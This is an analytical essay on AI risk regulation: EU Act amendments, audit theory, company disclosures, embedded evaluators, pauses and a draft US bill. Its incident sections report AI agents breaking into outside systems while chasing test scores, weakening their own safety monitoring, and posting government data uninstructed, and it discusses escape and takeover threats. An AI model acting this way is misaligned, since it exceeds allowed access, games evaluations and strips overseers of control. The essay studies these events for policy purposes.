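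Support for the amendment had shrunk during the negotiations. In March, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The share in favour fell from 89% of those voting or abstaining to 65%, and abstentions accounted for almost all of the change. It is unclear from the totals whether those who abstained thought the final law too weak or too strict.

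Critics attacked it from both directions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU delayed the demands without fixing the law, so companies will face the same burdens when the delay ends. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had warned that the wider digital package would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They were responding to leaked plans that also covered data protection, not judging the final AI amendment. If anything, Raposo's complaint that so much of the law survived is evidence against the strongest version of their warning.

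### Growth, signatures and the case for holding back

The EU amendment fits neither reading completely. Legislators delayed some duties to support growth, and those duties protect nobody until they apply. But legislators also kept most of the duties, added bans and allowed the Commission to start enforcing the rules on models. They would have had little reason to do this if pairing risk with innovation always put safety last.

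The second reading has a different weakness. International diplomacy cannot explain the EU amendment, because the EU did not need foreign signatures for its own law, although its legislators did have to find a majority. The claim that the pairing left duties intact means little for the summits, because their declarations had created no duties. A reasonable explanation for that is the range of governments that signed. Governments that disagree about regulation can all endorse "trustworthy" AI, while six like-minded governments were able to promise independent evaluation.

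Some supporters of regulation deny that it conflicts with innovation. ECFR calls the choice between them a false one, arguing that common rules give companies clear conditions and a level playing field. The G7 ministers likewise called secure and trustworthy AI "a foundation for accelerating innovation, trust, and adoption". This is often true. A bank, for example, is more likely to buy a model that independent experts have tested.

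But the argument works only for safety measures that help sell the product. Testing and filters can make customers more willing to use a model, whereas withholding it leaves them with nothing to use. A government that values safety because it promotes adoption therefore has a reason to improve a dangerous model, but it would need another reason to forgo it, such as the number of people who might die. The Bletchley signatories gave such a reason when they warned of catastrophe, but they did not say what developers should do if testing failed to make a model safe.

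The EU will face its own conflict between safety and growth again before December 2027. Legislators told the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid "further delays". If most of the standards are still missing by then, companies will be able to ask for a second postponement by citing the official reasons for the first.

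## Does auditing AI risk reduce it?

The duties that survived the EU's 2026 amendment mostly require companies to assess risks, record what they did about them and check the result. NIST's framework, the Hiroshima Code and the companies' own safety policies work in much the same way. All are based on the assumption that an organisation causes less harm if it manages its risks systematically and somebody checks that it does. Scholars of accounting, regulation and government doubted this long before ChatGPT. Studies of factories and workplaces show that some checks prevent harm, but those checks differ from most of the ones AI companies now face.

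### Power on auditors and their reputations

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, noticed that auditors first used "audit risk" to mean the chance that a company's accounts were materially wrong, and later also used it to mean the chance that a client's troubles would cost the auditors money or damage their reputation. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) calls the first a primary risk and the second a secondary risk. He argues that professions, insurers and governments increasingly manage secondary risks to avoid blame.

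In Power's account, the shift happens through internal control, meaning the rules, approvals and records managers use to keep an organisation in order. Officials and auditors turn hard problems into questions about these procedures. After the British doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients, for example, attention moved to systems for registering and monitoring doctors. Auditors have tended to give opinions on a company's processes, partly because they fear lawsuits if they vouch for the results. Employees then learn that a missing document could hurt them personally. Power observes that university references have become so bland that employers hire consultants to find out about graduates.

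The same could happen with CV-screening software. Suppose an engineer suspects that the tool marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. A proper investigation would take a month and might produce a document that a court could later read. Writing "bias: tested, residual risk acceptable" would take an afternoon and satisfy an auditor who checks only that every listed risk has an entry. Power stresses that such defensive behaviour is rational for each person, and he thinks this is why it is so hard to stop.

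Power's evidence is thin. He calls his survey of old accountancy magazines "impressionistic", and he does not measure how much effort organisations divert from primary risks. In *Organized Uncertainty* (Power, 2008), he nevertheless concludes that risk management has much less to do with real dangers than people might think, and more to do with accountability and legitimacy. He concedes that a firm whose main asset is its brand may have good reason to protect it. An AI company that fears a scandal over its image generator has a strong motive to fix the product, but a weaker motive to prevent harm that nobody could trace to the company.

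His remedies fit AI awkwardly. He wants organisations to question their own controls and experiment without blaming people, and he wants the public to accept that a reasonable expert judgement may turn out wrong. Any AI company would benefit if its engineers could report failed tests without fear. But developers already judge whether their own models are safe enough, and more trust in their judgement would leave outsiders with even less to check.

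### Regulators have reputations too

*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) extends the argument from companies to regulators. It distinguishes societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulators themselves. *Colonised by Risk* (Rothstein, 2006) explains how the two become entangled. Governments moved many decisions from ministries, where blame was hard to assign, to independent agencies under close scrutiny. Those agencies have to record failures and anticipate new ones, so they need a defence for the failures they cannot prevent.

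Regulators who base decisions on risk can defend themselves when something goes wrong, because a decision based on probabilities allows for failure from the start. An agency that inspects the 50 factories with the highest risk scores can justify its choice if the 51st explodes. Rothstein argues that regulators therefore begin to treat matters that nobody used to call risks, such as child welfare or the supervision of offenders, as problems of risk management, a process he calls "risk colonisation".

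The EU's small unit for evaluating AI models has to choose which ones to examine. It might start with a little-known model that is unusually good at biology if it ranked them by danger to society, or with the chatbot that newspapers write about most if it ranked them by danger to itself. Both rankings could use the same form and scores. Rothstein's theory is a reason to compare the unit's choices with the harms that later occur, but it does not prove that the unit is protecting itself.

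A small agency has to set priorities, and it is honest to admit that some failures will get through. That defence works for ordinary harms, but if an AI model caused a pandemic, no regulator could expect the public to accept that the model had ranked just below the cutoff for an audit.

### How a danger becomes a number

Other critics draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how authorities govern people by gathering knowledge about whole populations as well as by giving orders. Scholars call this approach governmentality. François Ewald wrote in an essay on insurance in *The Foucault Effect* (Burchell, Gordon and Miller, 1991) that "nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality." He meant that an insurer turns a real danger, such as a shipwreck, into a risk by treating it as an accident with a certain frequency in a population.

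In the same book, Ian Hacking gives the example of British friendly societies, which insured workers against sickness in the 1820s but did not know what to charge. Parliamentary committees asked whether sickness followed statistical laws, and the chief actuary for the national debt replied that no such law could exist. Within about a decade, investigators had found laws for particular trades and regions, so a labourer's risk of illness could be calculated and priced.

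A bias test does something similar to job applicants. It places a rejected woman in a group with an error rate, which the employer can decide is tolerable. The test can expose discrimination that no single applicant could have proved, but it can also make her rejection look like an acceptable error. O'Malley (2008) emphasises in *Governmentality and Risk* that risk techniques take many forms, with very different consequences for the people they govern. A bias test can let her challenge the decision, but not if the employer keeps the results to itself.

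Mitchell Dean goes further than Ewald in *Risk, calculable and incalculable* (2009), a chapter in a collection edited by Deborah Lupton, arguing that there are no incalculable risks because calculation is what makes something a risk. This is a useful warning about AI catastrophes, which have no past frequency to count. Evaluators instead count how many hacking exercises a model completes, and a reader can easily mistake that score for the probability of a disaster. But these writers explain how people come to see a danger as manageable, not whether managing it works. The friendly societies' tables were useful because workers fell ill at fairly regular rates.

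### Kaminski on fixing the technology

Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that legislators who borrowed risk regulation from other fields also took on its "policy baggage", including the assumption that people will use a technology despite its harms. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski describes choosing risk regulation as itself a choice to develop and use AI. Kaminski adopts the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for the habit of repairing a system so that it can be used, without first asking whether anyone should use it. For example, an employer may spend months making CV-screening software treat men and women alike and never discuss whether software should judge applicants at all.

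Kaminski also argues that risk regulation can disguise policy choices as technical ones, which another legal scholar, Wendy Wagner, calls the "science charade". When American regulators had to decide what animal studies of carcinogens meant for humans, they used a factor of one hundred. If animals tolerated a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, dividing by that factor would give:

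human limit = 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram

A factor of ten would have allowed 5 milligrams. The choice of factor is a judgement about how cautious to be. AI developers make similar judgements when they measure fairness. They can try to reject equal shares of men and women, or to wrongly reject equal shares of qualified men and qualified women. These aims often conflict, and no test can show which is just.

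An audit may leave out harms that are hard to measure. Kaminski cites a legal scholar's finding that the American nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify them. The same could happen with catastrophic AI risk, because the worst possibilities are often the hardest to quantify.

Kaminski accepts that risk regulation may be a "good-enough fit" for AI. Some of its oldest American forms are precautionary, and bar anyone from selling a new drug or running a nuclear reactor until an authority finds it safe enough. Kaminski criticizes the lighter rules in AI laws and proposals of the time, including the EU's 2021 draft AI Act. The criticism still applies to the final Act's duties for high-risk systems, but applies less well to the Code of Practice, whose signatories must hold back a model if they cannot make its systemic risks acceptable.

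### Four models of risk regulation

Kaminski identifies at least four models of risk regulation, which legislators often mix without saying so. The table adds the point on which each model is most open to criticism.

| Model | Where it comes from | What it is for | Example in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | American agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Measuring harms and comparing them with costs | Numerical limits on a system's errors | Ignores what nobody can count |
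| Democratic oversight | American environmental law | Informing the public before a project starts | A Washington State bill that would have required public comment | May produce disclosure without any change |
| Targeted enforcement | Britain's Hampton Report of 2005 | Concentrating inspectors where the risk is greatest | The EU's risk tiers | Regulators may protect themselves first |
| Enterprise risk management | Companies' internal practice | Helping an organisation control its own risks | NIST's framework | Outsiders see little of it |

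Power's criticism applies most strongly to enterprise risk management, because the company both creates the records and has a reputation to protect. Rothstein's criticism applies mainly to targeted enforcement. Democratic oversight, the model AI legislators have used least, is the best answer to the "science charade", because citizens can dispute the factor of one hundred before anyone builds anything.

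Different models of risk regulation can undermine one another. Staff may look less hard for weaknesses if their company has to publish every one they find, but if it publishes nothing, the public must take its word. Kaminski expects companies will never release much of what they do under AI risk regulation, even to regulators, and doubts they will reduce risks for the public without outside scrutiny.

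### What companies report

The Hiroshima reports are the largest international attempt to get AI companies to describe their risk management in a common format. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) covers submissions from 20 organisations, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now lists 25 for the first round, up from 19 initially. When it announced the results, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more secure, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

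That conclusion relies on what the companies wrote about themselves. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the submissions. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that reviewers of the first round found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify.

The exercise may still have improved management inside the companies, though nobody has shown that this led to fewer accidents. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists better coordination among the benefits participants reported. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) also find that documenting their practices was valuable to companies, both internally and externally. An engineer and a lawyer who have to write one answer together may each learn something from the other.

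In May 2026 the OECD replaced many open questions with structured ones, tailored to developers, application providers and users of AI. The new version also covers agents and systemic risks, and it invites companies to describe situations in which their systems could pose intolerable risks. But companies do not have to state which risks they face or match each safeguard to a risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any risks.

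Their own study suggests that this gap matters. They checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of these risks, as did an estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest. Companies in more vulnerable sectors were more likely to mention a risk, but those that experts considered most responsible for dealing with it were not. Among developers of general-purpose models, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

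Power would expect this pattern if companies mostly disclose the risks for which people already blame them. Another explanation is that discrimination has been a legal problem for employers for decades, so companies know how to write about it. The study measures disclosure, and a company may manage a risk that it never mentions in public. Its sample contains only 15 developers of general-purpose models and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies. It found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some safeguards, but they rarely linked them to particular risks, which a reader would need to know to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

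The EU's conformity assessments have produced even less evidence, because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The only finished European standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, so an assessor can already check a company's procedures against an official standard, but not its product's performance. That standard may have been finished first because committees find quality management easier to agree on. Kaminski worries that private standards bodies will decide contested policy questions, such as how much unfairness a hiring tool is allowed to show.

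### What the 2026 incidents reveal

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the systems of real organisations. All four companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks, but these were not enough to prevent a serious incident.

The failures were mostly in practice rather than in policy. OpenAI had left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An auditor would have found the mistake by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, but not by reading the test plan, which described the environment as closed.

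OpenAI disclosed a different problem in October, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In two cases, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An auditor could have confirmed that the monitoring system existed without noticing that it no longer worked properly.

These incidents do not show that risk management is useless. Nobody knows how many others the same companies prevented, and companies that test for dangerous abilities will have more accidents during tests than companies that don't test. OpenAI also changed its operations after the break-in. Power's theory of secondary risk would predict a new policy document, but it explains less well why a company would pay to monitor its most capable training runs constantly, unless another scandal would cost more.

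### Inspections that prevented harm

Researchers have measured the effects of inspections in other fields. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Random selection makes this strong evidence, because inspectors otherwise often visit a firm just after a bad accident, when its injury rate would probably fall anyway.

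Public reporting can also change how companies behave. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that when the British government required companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms. Unlike the Hiroshima reports, the British disclosures were compulsory, and they used a quantity that readers could compare between companies.

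Hiring software could follow these examples. Employers make many decisions, so an inspector could test a tool on thousands of applications, measure its errors and return a year later. Frontier models are harder. An injury rate tells an inspector whether a factory has become safer, but a catastrophe may be too rare to leave any such record. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing one each year. Its chance of a clean record over ten years is:

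0.99^10 ≈ 0.90, or 90%

Ten years without a disaster would therefore say little about whether its audits worked.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

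OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements address Power's main criticism. People inside a company can watch what its staff do, and are more likely to notice a live internet connection that the test plan rules out. They can also compare a public risk report with the evidence behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who argue that outside auditing and verification could make up for some weaknesses of voluntary self-governance.

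The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power and independence, however. Examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR's main power is to publish its findings. The companies also chose their evaluators and agreed the terms. It is too early to know whether the arrangements have prevented any harm.

### Telling a ritual from an effective audit

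An audit is informative only if dangerous systems are less likely to pass it than safe ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are dangerous. A ritual audit passes 95% of systems whether they are safe or not. The share of dangerous systems among those that pass is:

9.5 ÷ (85.5 + 9.5) = 10%

This is exactly what it was before the audit. A better audit also passes 95% of the safe systems, but only 20% of the dangerous ones:

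2 ÷ (85.5 + 2) ≈ 2.3%

Both audits produce certificates, and a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell them apart.

Whether auditing reduces risk can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

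*Audit Cards* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI evaluations. It notes that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice did not require companies' reports on their models to disclose conflicts of interest or provide channels for outside review.

| | Ritual audit | Effective audit | Embedded evaluators, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Policies and records | The system and what staff actually do | Internal work, within agreed limits at OpenAI |
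| Who chooses the auditor | The company | An independent body | The company |
| Who learns of a bad result | The company | The public or a regulator | The public, after possible redactions |
| What follows a bad result | A revised document | A required change, or no release | The company decides |
| How anyone knows it works | More companies pass | Less harm, or more hidden faults found | Not yet known |

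Rare disasters, in the last row, need a test that does not depend on waiting for one. Evaluators could secretly introduce harmless faults, such as a disabled monitoring alarm or a connection that should not exist, and count how many the company's checks find. Finding 18 out of 20 would be better evidence for the company's controls than any policy document, while finding only three would be a reason to delay its next training run.

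## Has risk language weakened calls for restraint?

In 2026, OpenAI stopped training its newest models after its agents had attacked outside systems, and Anthropic postponed its next model from November until at least January. Both companies used the language of risk and safeguards, which critics say makes such restraint look disproportionate. But both delays were voluntary, and the companies could end them at any time.

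Critics say that risk language displaces proposals to stop AI development, makes continuing look responsible, and sets the bar for intervention too high. Defenders reply that it is a step towards restraint. Others doubt that the wording matters much, because companies and countries compete whatever words they use.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk language displaces proposals to stop | Demands for a halt turn into demands for tests and reports | People who speak of risk also demand a halt |
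| It makes continued development look responsible | Companies cite their precautions as a reason to go on | Companies stop because their precautions are inadequate |
| It sets the bar too high | Officials may act only on proof of severe and imminent harm | Similar language supports earlier action |
| It is a step towards restraint | Governments first require assessments, then gain powers to act on them | Years of assessments lead to no such powers |
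| Competition decides | Nobody accepts a costly delay unless rivals do too | Somebody accepts one alone |

### From a pause to "pacing"

The best-known call to stop building more powerful AI systems is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Its signatories asked for a pause of at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They argued mainly from risk, warning of profound risks to society, including a loss of human control. They wanted developers to build more powerful systems only once confident of managing the risks. Risk language was therefore compatible with a demand to halt. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

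In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. He says the models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His objection is to the proposal's timing and does not result from its vocabulary. He also overlooks what governments could have done with the six months, which the signatories wanted them to use to build regulators and systems of oversight. Amodei himself now says that society needs more time for public deliberation.

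Better evidence for displacement comes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay Amodei wrote eight months earlier. He contrasted sober discussion of risk with "doomerism" and complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Lawfare quotes his advice to governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". If careful risk analysis becomes the test of a serious argument, people who want to stop can look unserious before anyone considers their reasons. But the test also leaves room for new evidence, which by September had persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown.

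In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from an option to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) presented this as a call for a pause, but Anthropic's wording was weaker because having the option to pause does not commit anyone to pausing.

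Employees of the leading laboratories made a similar request on 28 July in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that society might need to "buy time to address emerging risks", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The number of signatories soon reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), who lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the request, and points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was a request to prepare for later coordination, not to change the pace immediately.

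The call for a six-month halt was followed by a milder call for tools for a possible slowdown, which added to demands to stop rather than replacing them. The two statements came largely from different groups. Most organisers of the first did not run a frontier laboratory, while the signatories of the second worked in one. The Future of Life Institute did not soften its position in the meantime, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

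### OpenAI stops training

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and a second one at Modal Labs. Its agents had carried out both while trying to get a higher test score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. This emphasis on resilience is close to riskification.

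*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The Associated Press dates the first halt to July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that about a week later, at a staff meeting, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. An agreement with competitors looked difficult.

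OpenAI then paused training alone for a second time. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, for the Associated Press, that over the summer the company's agents found developer keys that gave access to government data while searching the Department of Education's website. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. Neither case appeared to expose anything secret. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

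These pauses are strong evidence against the claim that risk language rules out stopping. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models before they had seriously harmed anyone, and it said it did so because safeguards were inadequate, which is a standard idea in risk management.

OpenAI's two pauses also support the claim that risk language makes continued development look responsible. OpenAI treated stopping as a chance to make repairs before continuing work. It would resume once it was confident in new safeguards, rather than after a fixed period like the six months that the 2023 signatories had wanted. Whatever effect the pauses had on training, they did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, its most capable public model, between them.

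### Amodei's case against stopping

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He mixed the language of risk, control and threat. He wrote of risks that developers could reduce and systems that might escape human control, and he warned that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Yet he stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

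In November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, summarises them:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
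- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

Amodei's plan is the strongest recent case for risk language as a step towards restraint because it includes a power to block training. EU officials can withdraw a model from the market but have no express power to stop a training run. Under Amodei's plan, an assessment at the start of training could give officials the evidence they need to intervene before a dangerous model exists. In an earlier essay, Amodei presented transparency rules as preparation for a fast reaction later (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

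The power remains a proposal. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January.

The same essay also supports the critics. Amodei writes that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", and that good choices can make the risks "very small". This comes close to the techno-correctionist habit that Kaminski criticises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that good management will be enough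 for superintelligence. If he is right, a well-run company can look responsible while building a system that nobody can control.

Amodei rejects a pause for more varied reasons than this criticism suggests. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The first reason concerns a threat from rivals, and the second is an ordinary trade-off. Only the third depends on confidence in managing risk, and he says Anthropic would stop if it lost that confidence.

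### How long is a slowdown?

Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

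Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it can improve itself. If every wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the total delay would be:

| Proposal | Wait per generation | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | 84 days |
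| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | About 54 months |

The true delays would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. The figures are still useful to compare with Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His proposed law might add about a year, but Anthropic's voluntary wait would add less than three months. All three proposals aim to reduce risk, yet the longest delay is almost twenty times the shortest. People can evidently use the language of risk to ask for a great deal of restraint or very little.

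Häggström wants AI development to stop completely. He compares it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's latest offer amounts to slowing to 85. Slowing down would only delay disaster if researchers learned nothing in the extra time, but Amodei expects them to use it to learn how current models go wrong. The case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on whether safety research can catch up in that time, and describing the danger as a "risk" does not settle that question.

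### The bill that required imminent danger

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is the best evidence that risk-based rules can set the threshold for intervention too high. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

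The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year

Suppose another model has escaped into a hospital's computers and has a 90% chance of killing 60 people this week:

0.9 × 60 = 54 expected deaths

A judge could easily find the second danger imminent but not the first, even though the first is far larger, because it is possible that nobody is yet planning the attack that would cause the pandemic.

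The procedure would make intervention harder still. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Critics see the same imbalance in proportionality clauses.

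The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim therefore argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. He credits it with good provisions on company security, and with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

It is less clear that risk language produced this high bar. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported giving officials the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", a standard that does not require the harm to be imminent. In a framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) called for an agency "with the authority to act on the results" of safety tests. Anthropic said the October draft represented that framework. In November, Amodei supported a power to block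 internal training. Within six months, the company and its chief executive had used the language of catastrophic risk to support three quite different powers.

Other American proposals vary in the same way. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July that would require evaluators to hold licences. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft in which Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

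The imminence requirement fits threat language better than risk language, because riskification justifies safety margins long before anyone is about to attack. A law based on riskification could let officials act against the first model in the example because of what it made possible.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the high bar into the draft to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. That motive is plausible, and some judicial review is reasonable, because a government that can stop any model it dislikes could use that power to punish a company for political reasons. But a court could review the decision without requiring the government to wait until disaster is near.

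The draft immediately put Anthropic on the defensive, as Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Stanciuc (2026) describes the company's promise to revise it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The critics who pushed for these changes based their own arguments on catastrophic risk.

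### Burnham and the language of control

If risk language suppressed proposals to stop, a politician who spoke mainly about control should find it easier to propose stopping. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke mainly about control on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

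Taken literally, that principle could require developers not to build an AI that designs its own successor if nobody can guarantee control over it. Burnham did not draw this conclusion. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check that developers are "managing those risks", and the public should have confidence that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

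None of the guardrails calls for a halt, and the third is ordinary risk management, so the change of vocabulary left the remedies much the same. Burnham's diplomatic position may explain why. In September he told the United Nations that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI standards, hours after President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Washington would have been even less likely to accept a proposal to stop training. Governments have not yet negotiated the compact, so it is too early to judge it.

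### Would threat language work better?

Some critics would prefer governments to call advanced AI a threat to humanity, which could convey more urgency and might justify controls that companies would otherwise resist. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells disagree, arguing that threat language makes rival states less willing to cooperate, but their study examined texts and not the consequences of those texts.

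In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot", according to Condon. Here the threat is that a foreign country might catch up, so a pause looks dangerous and speed looks like protection. Amodei's first objection to a pause has the same structure, although he also wants to slow down.

A threat from the technology itself could have the opposite effect, because an AI that escaped in one country could harm both. In the same week as his remarks, Trump and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei notes that the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither government agreed to delay a model. Still, the agreement suggests that rivalry need not prevent all cooperation. It also suggests that people who use threat language should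 say whether they mean a threat from China, America or AI itself.

Threat language also tends to give the executive wide discretion, as the draft bill shows, and companies that fear how officials would use that discretion have a reason to lobby for narrow powers. A precautionary rule with a published threshold would give officials less freedom to choose their targets and could still stop a model early.

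### Words or competition?

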